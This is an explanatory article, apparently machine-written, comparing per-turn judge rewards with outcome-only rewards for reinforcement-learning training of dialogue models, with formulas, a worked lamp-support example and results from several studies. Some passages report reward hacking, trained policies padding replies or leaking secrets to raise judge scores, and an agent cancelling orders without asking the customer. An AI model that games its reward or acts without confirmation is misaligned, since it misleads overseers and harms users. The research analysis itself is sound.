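# Turn-by-turn judge rewards and outcome-only rewards in dialogue training

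## How dialogue models are trained with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of large language models first applied this method to single replies. A tutoring session or support chat runs over many replies, so the developer has to decide what to score. An outcome reward is a single number for the whole conversation, given after it ends. A process reward is a number for one reply, often given by a second model that acts as a judge. Researchers call rewards dense when they arrive at every turn.

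Researchers disagree about how to reward dialogue models during training. Some score every turn with a judge, and others reward only the outcome. A third approach works out each turn's credit from the outcome. A fourth has an overseer approve each step and excludes later events from that step's reward. Most experiments train open models of 3 to 35 billion parameters on conversations with simulated users, so their results may not carry over to the largest commercial models or to human users.

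### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a customer's new lamp arrives broken and they need a replacement before Saturday, but they open a support chat with only "my lamp is broken." The model in training, known as the policy, selects each reply based on the conversation so far, so its input doesn't yet include the deadline. If the policy's next reply is a question about timing, the customer would mention the deadline. If it is an immediate refund offer, the customer might get annoyed and refuse, and the conversation would continue from there.

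Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, model dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. The state at turn $k$ consists of the visible history $h^k$ and the user's hidden goal $g$. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, draws a reply $y^k$ from $\pi_\theta(y \mid h^k)$. A turn is one such reply together with the conversation that led to it. The user's next message depends on the history, the reply and the goal, and follows the distribution $P_U(x^{k+1} \mid h^k, y^k, g)$. After $K$ turns the conversation ends, and the whole exchange $\tau$ receives one reward $R(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. Training aims to maximize the expected value of $R$. A rollout is one complete conversation that the policy produces during training.

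The description is older than language models. *Recent advances in conversational NLP* (2019) traces the fully observed version to 1998 and the partially observed version to 2000. In *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013) explained that the change came because systems built on the fully observed version degraded quickly as uncertainty about the user's intention grew. Speech recognition errors also hid part of the state in those systems. Typed chat removes that source of uncertainty, so the main thing still hidden is the user's goal.

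$P_U$ is unknown for real users, and training takes too many rollouts to run them all with people, so developers usually have another language model play the user. These user simulators can be inaccurate. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to serve a user. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when prompted frontier models played the user. Assistant models play cooperative and explicit users, which real customers often are not. Two smaller pretrained models had the opposite effect, lowering the agent's success rate by about 15 points.

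### From a reward to a change in the model

The return of a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation:

$$G_k = r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Language models are typically trained with $\gamma = 1$, so if the only reward is the outcome reward, every turn has the same return, $R(\tau)$.

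Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the update that most current methods share, the policy gradient. For one rollout it reads

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^k \mid h^k).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes reply $y^k$ more likely after history $h^k$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The advantage $A_k$ measures how much better the reply or rollout scored than some baseline. The update makes the reply more likely if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The user's messages contribute no gradient term because their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they affect the update only through the histories they create.

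The baseline is there to cut noise. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then without a baseline even a poor conversation pushes its own replies up a little, and learning depends on good conversations pushing harder. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply leaves the expected update unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the return from each point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ outputs from the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

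$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With outcome rewards, every token of output $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. In dialogue training, each output is a whole rollout, and all the rollouts start from the same opening.

Suppose the lamp conversation runs four times, with four turns in each run, and the outcome rewards are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.16, 0, 0.01 and 0.09, so the variance is 0.065 and the standard deviation is about 0.255.

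| Rollout | Outcome reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 | +1.57 | +1.57 | +1.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 | −1.18 | −1.18 | −1.18 |

(Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which shrinks A's advantage to +1.36 and changes nothing else of interest.)

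Suppose that in the second turn of rollout A, the model falsely told the customer that the shop never replaces damaged goods. The customer objected, and the model took the statement back in its third turn and booked a delivery for Friday in its fourth. The update gives the false statement the same +1.57 as the booking. If rollout D opened with the right question, the update makes that question less likely.

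This is less damaging than it looks from one group. Over many rollouts, conversations that contain the false statement should end worse on average than those that don't, and the pushes in the wrong direction should cancel out. Longer conversations need more rollouts for this to happen. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (the problem of working out which turns caused a good or bad outcome), puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. In tasks that long, a single wrong action at turn 3 can cause dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty.

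If all rollouts in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group (*VeriGate*, 2026). Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, tiny differences in reward can also produce large updates. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the first rollout an advantage of +1.41, nearly as much as rollout A got for a lead of 0.4. If the rewards come from a judge, a gap of 0.01 may well be noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division.

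Comparing the second turns of rollouts A and B does not reliably solve the credit problem, because they answer different messages from the customer. A difference in score may reflect the situation more than the reply. A fair comparison needs several replies to the same history, at every turn. *MICA* (2026) notes that the number of rollouts then grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue. For example, four alternatives at each of four turns make 256 conversations.

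### Frequency, source and later credit

Developers can choose separately how often a dialogue model receives reward, who or what gives it, and whether a turn also gets credit for later rewards. People arguing about "turn-level reward" often treat these three choices as one.

A dialogue system can receive a reward at every turn without a judge scoring each turn. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained a spoken restaurant guide with a fixed reward of −1 at every turn, plus 20 at the end if the dialogue succeeded. A successful dialogue therefore returned 12 if it took 8 turns and 8 if it took 12, so the turn-level reward favoured shorter dialogues. The team compared two ways of deciding whether a dialogue earned the final 20 points. The baseline system used knowledge of the task set for each paid user, together with that user's own report. The new system used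 a neural network that rated the finished dialogue without knowing the task. After training, users reported success in 89.5% of dialogues with the new system and 84.9% with the baseline.

A reward can come from a rule, a person or a judge, and a judge can be either a trained reward model or a prompted language model. A trained reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. In the common method that Lambert describes, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and training fits the scores $r$ so that the probability of preferring reply 1 over reply 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Other reward models learn from labels on outcomes or on single steps. A prompted judge needs no such training, because the developer writes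 instructions (what counts as helpful, what to ignore), adds the text to be scored, and reads the verdict from the model's written answer. The developer can change the standard by rewriting the instructions, whereas changing a reward model's standard requires new data.

The two kinds overlap, since some developers train models specifically to write critiques and verdicts. It is also unclear which kind is better. Lambert reports that judges that write out their verdicts tend to score lower than other reward models on reward-model benchmarks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in some reasoning tasks, such judges typically do better than score-only models built on the same base. Both kinds make mistakes, which allows reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure,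 or while making it worse.

The choice of whether to credit a turn for later scores is the easiest to miss. Suppose a judge scores the four turns of rollout A at 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. If each turn gets only its own score, the false statement at turn 2 clearly scores lowest. If each turn gets its undiscounted return, the totals are 2.5, 1.7, 1.6 and 0.9, and the false statement gets more than the booking, mostly because more turns come after it. A baseline for each position in the conversation can correct for the number of remaining turns, but not for crediting turn 2 with the later recovery.

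A clarifying question may get a low score from a judge and still improve every later reply. If training credits each turn with only its own score, the policy learns to ask such questions only when the judge already values them. Published methods differ in how they assign credit. For process rewards, the version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* credits each step with the sum of the normalised scores from that step onwards. *UserRL* (2025), a training framework for conversational agents, has separate settings for assigning reward to turns and scoring whole trajectories. Adding turn scores to an outcome reward can also change which policy is best, except in special forms such as potential-based shaping, which adds only changes in a score of the state.

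### The comparison in mathematics

Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision of language models in detail on school mathematics, where each solution is a series of written steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% after training on final answers alone and 22.3% after imitating human-written solutions. Reasoning errors differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final-answer correctness, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. That method rewarded each step as a separate episode, so no step received credit for later ones.

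In a study by Uesato and colleagues, a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right became something close to a judge of individual steps. It agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Using this model as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of checking final answers directly, cut the rate of flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

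In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the harder MATH benchmark and far more feedback, with 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their process-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than an outcome-trained one. Because the two large models had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison at small scale on identical solutions, using labels from the large process-trained model, and process supervision again did better. The team used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore shows which reward model ranks solutions better, but not how a policy behaves when it is trained to score well. On that question, Liu and colleagues found the advantage of process reward models less clear, with outcome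 rewards sometimes ahead.

Correctness is easier to define for a step in a mathematical solution than for most turns in a conversation. Uesato and colleagues could define a major mistake for annotators as a step that states something incorrect, or one that must be undone before the right solution can be reached. Later work found less laborious ways to label steps, such as sampling many continuations and counting how many reach the right answer, or, in *LeanPRM* (2026), grounding the labels in the proof checker Lean. Some conversational turns can be checked in a similar way, such as one that says whether a shop replaces damaged goods. But no such check can settle whether turn 2 should have asked about the deadline or apologised first, because that depends on what this customer wants and how they will react.

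Liu and colleagues distinguish step labels that mean the step is correct in itself from labels that mean it raises the chance of a good final result. In mathematics the two mostly agree, but in conversation they can differ. Uesato and colleagues give the example of manipulation, which may increase users' reported satisfaction. The outcome is also hard to define. Su and colleagues remarked that success is well defined in a game but ambiguous in a dialogue. They used a narrow test of whether the system had supplied everything the user asked for about a restaurant that met the user's constraints.

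## The case for scoring every turn with a judge

Advocates of turn-by-turn judging point to the lamp example, where an outcome reward reinforced a false statement as strongly as the booking that rescued the conversation. Enough rollouts would show which of the two helped, but trainers rarely have enough. *MICA*, a method for training emotional support models, samples four rollouts per scenario, each of which can run to 15 or 30 turns depending on the model. An outcome reward would therefore provide only four scores for as many as 120 replies.

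In some agent tasks, several rollouts reach the same point, so the trainer can fairly compare what the agent did next in each. For example, an agent that browses the web may reach the same page in several rollouts. This comparison is rarely possible in conversations, because they diverge after the first reply and are unlikely to reach the same point again.

Zhang states what a fair comparison would require. Let $z$ be everything that affects the rest of the conversation just before a reply, including the user's hidden goal. The credit due to reply $a$ over an alternative $a'$ is

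$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z\right],$$

where $\tau^{a}$ is the conversation that continues from $a$. A trainer who restores $z$, tries both replies and lets the same policy finish both conversations gets an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Nobody can rewind a real customer in this way. A simulated customer can start again from turn 3, provided the software also restores the simulator's hidden state, but the 256 conversations needed to try four alternatives at each of four turns grow to more than a billion at 15 turns.

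That figure overstates the difficulty, because a trainer doesn't have to expand every branch. Trying three other replies at each turn of one finished 15-turn conversation, with one continuation each, requires 45 extra conversations. That is still about eleven times as many rollouts as *MICA* uses per scenario, and a single continuation is a noisy measure of a reply's value. *MICA* also rejects PPO's return-predicting model, because its errors can build up over long conversations.

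A judge scores a reply from the text, which avoids the extra conversations. But according to Zhang's analysis, the score remains a proxy for $\Delta$ until someone checks it against comparisons of that kind.

### Labels made with hindsight

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for SOTOPIA, a role-play environment in which two language models each receive a character and a private goal. In one scene, two campers have a single blanket on a cold night, and one has to persuade the other to share it. When the conversation ends, GPT-4o rates how far each character reached its goal, from 0 to 10. The paper argues that the quality of a single utterance is only weakly related to this score, since a misleading claim can help win a negotiation. Its method has four steps.

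1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios, and each finished conversation $\tau$ receives a goal score $G$.
2. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and gives each utterance $a_t$ a share $A(a_t, \tau)$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the result. The label for the utterance is $r_t = G \times A(a_t, \tau)$.
3. A reward model, also with 7 billion parameters, learns to predict these labels from the utterance and the conversation before it. It never sees what came afterwards.
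4. The policy first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It then writes 16 alternative replies to the same history, the reward model scores them, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely.

Rollout A of the lamp conversation has an outcome reward of 0.9. Shares of 0.3, 0, 0.5 and 1 would give its four replies labels of 0.27, 0, 0.45 and 0.9, so the false statement would no longer receive as much reward as the booking. But it would receive as much as a harmless remark that changed nothing, because shares cannot be negative. The labelling instructions also require GPT-4o to judge how critical an utterance was and ignore how good it was, so a misleading claim that works can get a high share.

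Step 4 avoids the problem of diverging conversations because GRPO compares 16 replies to the same history, and none of the 16 conversations has to continue. The policy gets no credit for later turns, so any foresight it acquires has to come from the reward model, which learned to estimate from the conversation so far how much a reply would matter.

The full method also labels each utterance for how much it helped the characters' relationship and how much new information it brought in, then averages the three dimensions. With GPT-4o as the other character, the trained model scored 7.17 for goal completion on the 14 hardest scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. A rival training method with the same base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored slightly higher on the full set, at 8.41 and 8.42 respectively. The lead over GPT-4o on the hard set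 may be within the variation between evaluations, since the appendix gives 7.39 for what appears to be the same pairing.

The ablations are more informative about turn-level reward. In these, the other character was the imitation-trained model.

| Labels used in training | Goal score, hard set |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| Full score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Full score for one decisive utterance, zero for the rest | 6.64 |
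| Score divided among the utterances | 6.74 |
| Independent share for each utterance | 7.21 |
| Independent shares, three dimensions | 7.81 |
| The same, but labelled without hindsight | 6.69 |

Giving every utterance the conversation's full score left the policy worse than no reinforcement learning at all, but this baseline is not ordinary outcome-only training. Yu and colleagues still trained a reward model on the labels and updated the policy one reply at a time, so the reward model had to predict a conversation's outcome from a single reply. The policy never received the actual score of a conversation it had completed. The result shows how much the labels matter within this method, but not how GRPO on whole conversations would have done.

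The last row of the table matters more for the general question because it tests the simplest form of turn-level reward, scoring each reply as it arrives. GPT-4o labelled each utterance from the preceding history alone, and training produced no gain. Even with a strong judge, training helped here only when the judge could see how the conversation turned out.

The step from 7.21 to 7.81 deserves more caution. Doubling the weight of any one of the three dimensions lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30, below the imitation model. So the winning recipe was the best of several that the team tried on the same 14 scenarios. Human raters also saw much less of this improvement. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced which conversation, rated 28 conversations per method:

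| Method | GPT-4o rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method based on imitation and self-training | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Turn labels for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Turn labels for three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4o, but they put the benefit of the two extra dimensions at 0.09 points, compared with GPT-4o's 0.60. With only 28 conversations per method, a difference of 0.09 is weak evidence of a benefit. The evidence for the turn labels is stronger. When four people labelled the utterances in 20 conversations, GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, and their labels correlated with each other's at 0.72 to 0.93.

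Yu and colleagues checked for reward hacking by varying the evaluator and partner models. Five different evaluators gave the full method between 7.35 and 8.25, and each rated it above the imitation model. It also scored higher with all five partner models, by margins ranging from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tests of toxic text and moral judgement, the trained policy roughly matched or beat the imitation model. They concluded that the gains did not come from reward hacking.

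These swaps make it unlikely that the policy had only learned the quirks of one model. They are weaker evidence against its having learned habits that language models in general reward, and two results in the appendix leave room for doubt. Average reply length rose from 37 words in the imitation model to 77, and conversations grew from about 14 turns to 20. The team counts this as richer engagement, but it could equally be padding that model judges score highly. The reward also left out secret-keeping, which SOTOPIA scores from −10 to 0, and that score fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set. The policy may have reached more of its goals partly by revealing things its character was supposed to hide.

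### Reward for a change in the user's state

*SOTOPIA-RL* can label a turn only after the conversation ends. *MICA*, first posted in March 2026 as MAPO, has the judge keep a running estimate of the user's state and rewards each reply for improving that state.

The training environment, adapted from a benchmark called EMPA, simulates a user in need of emotional support. The judge tracks three kinds of need: to have someone understand the situation (cognitive), to receive comfort (affective) and to feel able to act (proactive). The state is a point $(x, y, z)$, and the origin stands for a user whose needs have all been met. After each reply the judge gives a change in each coordinate. The reward is the resulting fall in distance to the origin:

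$$\phi_k = \sqrt{x_k^2 + y_k^2 + z_k^2}, \qquad r_k = \phi_{k-1} - \phi_k.$$

Suppose a user starts at (−2, −6, −3), lacking comfort most of all. The distance is 7. A reply that the judge scores (0, 3, 0) moves the user to (−2, −3, −3), which reduces the distance to 4.69 and gives a reward of 2.31. A reply scored (3, 0, 0), perhaps a sharp analysis of the user's problem, moves the user to (1, −6, −3) and gives a reward of only 0.22. Both replies got three points from the judge, but the reward is larger for the one that met the greater need.

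*MICA* combines two advantages for each reply. To capture delayed effects, it computes the return $G_{i,k}$ of turn $k$ in rollout $i$, with a discount factor of 0.95, and compares it with the returns of the other rollouts at the same turn number. To capture the immediate effect, it compares the reward $r_{i,k}$ with the rewards of all turns in all four rollouts. The final advantage weights the two equally:

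$$A_{i,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{G_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns at turn $k$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of all the immediate rewards in the group. Returns drift as a conversation goes on, so each turn number needs its own baseline. Immediate rewards showed no such trend in the team's data, so they share one baseline.

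The return gives a clarifying question credit for the progress it makes possible, and the immediate reward keeps a bad reply's credit from depending entirely on a later recovery. But turn 5 of one rollout still follows a different history from turn 5 of another. *MICA* doesn't use the matched comparison that Zhang describes, and relies on the judge to score progress comparably from different starting points.

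The team gives a statistical reason for weighting the immediate reward and the return equally. If each has variance 1 and their correlation is $c$, a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the return has variance $1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-c)$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 0.5$. The team acknowledges that low variance does not guarantee a good policy, so it also tried eleven values of $\alpha$ on Qwen2.5-7B. Equal weights passed 9.0 of EMPA's 30 test cases on average, compared with 8.0 for the immediate reward alone and 8.4 for the return alone. The main benefit was more consistent results, with a standard deviation over five trials of 0.71, compared with 2.55 for the immediate reward alone. Giving the return more weight also lengthened conversations, from about 27 turns to 32.

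The comparison with GRPO is unusually clean. The GRPO baseline used the same judge and the same turn scores, but added them up and gave every turn the total. When the rewards are changes in distance, the intermediate distances cancel in the sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k = \phi_0 - \phi_K.$$

The total depends only on where the user started and finished, so the baseline is in effect an outcome reward from the same judge. Rewards of this form come from potential-based shaping, but because of *MICA*'s normalisation, the theorem that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not automatically apply. The team also ran a second algorithm, REINFORCE++, once with the summed score and once with each turn's own score. The EMPA scores below are averaged over three runs.

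| Base model | Untrained | GRPO, summed score | REINFORCE++, summed score | REINFORCE++, turn scores | *MICA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Turn scores beat the summed score for every model, and *MICA*'s mixture added another 4.6 to 7.9 points. This is the best evidence for scoring every turn, because the judge, the simulated user and the number of rollouts stayed the same. The benefit varied widely. Switching REINFORCE++ from the summed score to turn scores gained 18.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B but only 3.3 on Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size.

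Gains on other tests were much smaller. On EQ-Bench, which uses role-play and analysis tasks to test emotional intelligence, *MICA* beat GRPO by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B (55.8 against 54.6) and by 1.1 on Qwen3-32B (75.7 against 74.6). The largest difference was 3.0 points, on Qwen3-14B. On EmoBench, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about emotions, the differences ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 points. Some shrinkage is to be expected, since neither test requires a long supportive conversation. But EMPA also scores the policy on the same three dimensions the policy was trained to improve, so part of the large gain on EMPA may be specific to its scoring method.

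Rewarding the change in distance worked better than rewarding the distance itself. If the reward is the distance, a reply is credited or blamed for everything said before it, and a careless reply late in a good conversation can earn more than a careful one in a bad conversation. In tests on Qwen3-8B with the same judge and a single baseline for all turns, training on the distance scored 18.2 on EMPA and training on the change scored 38.5. When the baseline was computed separately for each turn number, the scores were closer, at 31.5 and 34.0, presumably because late replies were then compared only with other late replies.

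To test how much the results depended on the judge, the team retrained all four models with MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7 in place of Qwen3-235B. EMPA scores changed little. The largest spread among the three judges was 2.7 points, on Qwen2.5-7B, where *MICA* led GRPO by 30.0 points. They also had these judges and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same fixed conversations. The cosine similarity between their three-part scores, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, was at least 0.78 for every pair.

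The training result is more persuasive than the cosine figure. In the paper's sample dialogue, the judge gives (1, 1, 1) to 11 of the 12 replies and (1, 3, 3) to the other. Those two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.93, so judges that mostly give small positive scores on all three dimensions will seem to agree whether or not they can tell good replies from bad ones. This is only one pleasant dialogue, though, and it may not be typical. Swapping judges also can't reveal an error that all the judges share, since they all used the same three-dimensional scheme.

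*MICA* needs no more rollouts than GRPO, but scoring them with a judge took 30 to 90 minutes per training step, depending on the judge and the size of the policy. The team names the need for dense, turn-by-turn feedback as the method's main limitation, because most real settings have no environment that supplies it.

### Spoken tool use, empathetic reasoning and customer service

When a program can check the final result, a judge can focus on explaining it. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on τ-bench's retail tasks. A program compares the agent's changes to the shop's database with the correct ones and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Plain GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 42.6% to 51.3%, but it also made the model overconfident. The model sometimes cancelled orders without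 asking the customer to confirm, and it wrote "wait" less often in its reasoning, a sign that it was checking itself less.

The TARL method gives a judge the whole conversation together with the correct actions. The judge scores each turn 1 if it was sound, 0 for a minor slip that the agent later corrected, and −1 for a major error such as cancelling the wrong order. Only one turn per conversation can receive −1, and mistakes that follow from it receive 0. This rule makes the judge separate the cause of a failure from its consequences, which an outcome reward cannot do. TARL then combines the turn scores with the checked result. Success adds 10 points, sound turns add at most 5 however long the conversation is, and a major error subtracts 5.

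Tan and colleagues report a success rate more than 6% above strong reinforcement learning baselines in text, and more than 20% above the base model in speech. Neither figure isolates the judge's effect, because the text result also includes the effect of mixing mathematics problems into training, which the team did to keep the model exploring, and the speech result compares a trained model with an untrained one.

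*PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores the individual steps within a turn. Before replying, its emotional support model analyses the conversation, infers the user's emotional state from text and sometimes a photograph of their face, and chooses a strategy. A reward model trained on human annotations gives 0.5 points for each step it rates as correct and 0.5 if the reply is at least as good as a reference reply. A complete format adds 1 point. The same reward model judges both the reasoning and the reply because separate judges sometimes contradicted each other. For instance, one might approve a plan to comfort the user while the other approved a reply full of practical advice.

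This reward model caught 67% of faulty analyses of the conversation, 43% of faulty strategy choices and only 30% of faulty readings of the user's emotions. GPT-4o, without special training, caught at most 11% at each step. Even so, reinforcement learning raised the policy's score on SAGE, a test with simulated users, from 26.0 after supervised fine-tuning to 73.5. Most of this gain recovered what fine-tuning had lost, since the original Qwen3-VL model had scored 72.5. The policy also grew repetitive late in training, so the team divided the reward by a factor that rises when a reply resembles the other sampled replies or earlier messages. With this penalty, the SAGE score reached 85.1. The step-by-step reward alone had put the policy 1 point above the original model, and the penalty added another 11.6 points.

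Customer service adds a cost that a judge of conversational quality may not notice. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, built simulated disputes from data at the delivery company Meituan, in which an agent can calm a customer by handing out a voucher. Their method, InteractCS-RL, has a judge score each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 against written principles for logic, empathy and company rules. The weighted total $P_{i,k}$ joins the simulated customer's final satisfaction $R_i$:

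$$A_{i,k} = \operatorname{Norm}\left(R_i + P_{i,k} - \lambda v_{i,k}\right).$$

The term $v_{i,k}$ is 1 if the reply issues a voucher and 0 otherwise. A controller adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ during training to hold vouchers to about 30% of conversations. Each reply is rewarded for the outcome and its own score, but not for the scores of later replies.

On the harder customers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 2.74 for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.67 for GRPO. The 2.74 had a standard deviation of 0.10 over three test runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The judge had a clearer effect on the logic of the dialogue, which scored 10.07 out of 12 with it and 9.56 without it. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the trained model solved 21.1% of retail tasks, compared with 15.8% after supervised fine-tuning, but that comparison includes no outcome-only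 run.

Gao and colleagues also removed the outcome reward and the voucher penalty, leaving only the judge's turn scores. The logic score rose to 10.21, satisfaction fell to 2.42, and the agent issued vouchers in 41.2% of conversations.

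## The case for rewarding only the outcome

Supporters of outcome-only rewards could point to that last run by Gao and colleagues, which used only turn scores. The company wanted satisfied customers at a controlled cost, but the turn scores measured something else. An outcome reward is at least meant to measure the result the company wants.

Every extra learned score is another possible source of error. The developer has to choose what it measures and how much it counts, and a bad choice does harm, as Yu and colleagues found when they added believability to their reward. A judge of single turns favours replies that look good at the time. In the lamp conversation, three questions in a row might look like stalling but still lead to the right replacement sooner than an immediate offer would. An outcome reward leaves the policy free to learn to ask those questions.

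### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process rewards

The best-known success of outcome rewards comes from mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a reasoning model. An initial version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and used no human-written solutions. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests, and a second rule rewarded the required format. Nothing scored the reasoning that led to the answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

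The model also began to check its own work. It used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as training progressed. "Wait" became common only after about 8,000 steps. The team had left out human demonstrations because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

In January 2025 the team explained why it had given up on process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. The team also wrote that using a learned model to supply the process reward "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model takes additional computing power and complicates the whole procedure. The team still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches.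 It gave no figures for the failed attempt and cautioned that the failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

Later work supports these reasons only in part. Defining a step is much easier in conversation, because each turn can serve as one. Labelling steps has become easier in mathematics, with methods such as *LeanPRM*, but it is still hard in conversation. The turn labels in *SOTOPIA-RL* produced no gain unless GPT-4o had read the whole conversation first. The claim that reward hacking "inevitably" follows is stronger than the evidence supports, because *SOTOPIA-RL* and *MICA* both improved their policies with turn scores from models, though those policies were much smaller than DeepSeek's.

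*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says DeepSeek chose outcome rewards mainly because the answers could be checked, which made process rewards unnecessary. It warns that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also argues that step rewards would have kept the model from learning to correct itself. That is plausible but speculative, and outcome rewards don't reliably teach self-correction either. In Tan and colleagues' retail conversations, GRPO with an outcome reward made the model write "wait" less often.

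DeepSeek also had far more data than dialogue researchers usually do. R1-Zero generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million answers, and a program could check them with little computation. With that many samples, much of the noise in credit assignment averages out. *MICA* had only four rollouts per scenario, and each needed a simulated user. Model size mattered too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, although a later run with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did.

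### Why a single total can be enough

A single reward for a whole conversation can produce, on average, the same update as a reward for every turn. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Their theorem concerns the tokens of a single response, but the argument is easier to follow with turns.

Suppose each turn $k$ earns a true reward $r_k$, which nobody needs to know, and the outcome reward is the sum of these rewards. The standard update multiplies the gradient term for turn $k$ by the return $G_k$, while outcome-only training multiplies it by the total $R(\tau)$. Without discounting, the difference is whatever the conversation had earned before turn $k$:

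$$R(\tau) - G_k = r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}.$$

That amount, call it $c$, is already fixed when the policy chooses reply $k$. It therefore works like a baseline and drops out of the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h^k)\right] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid h^k) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

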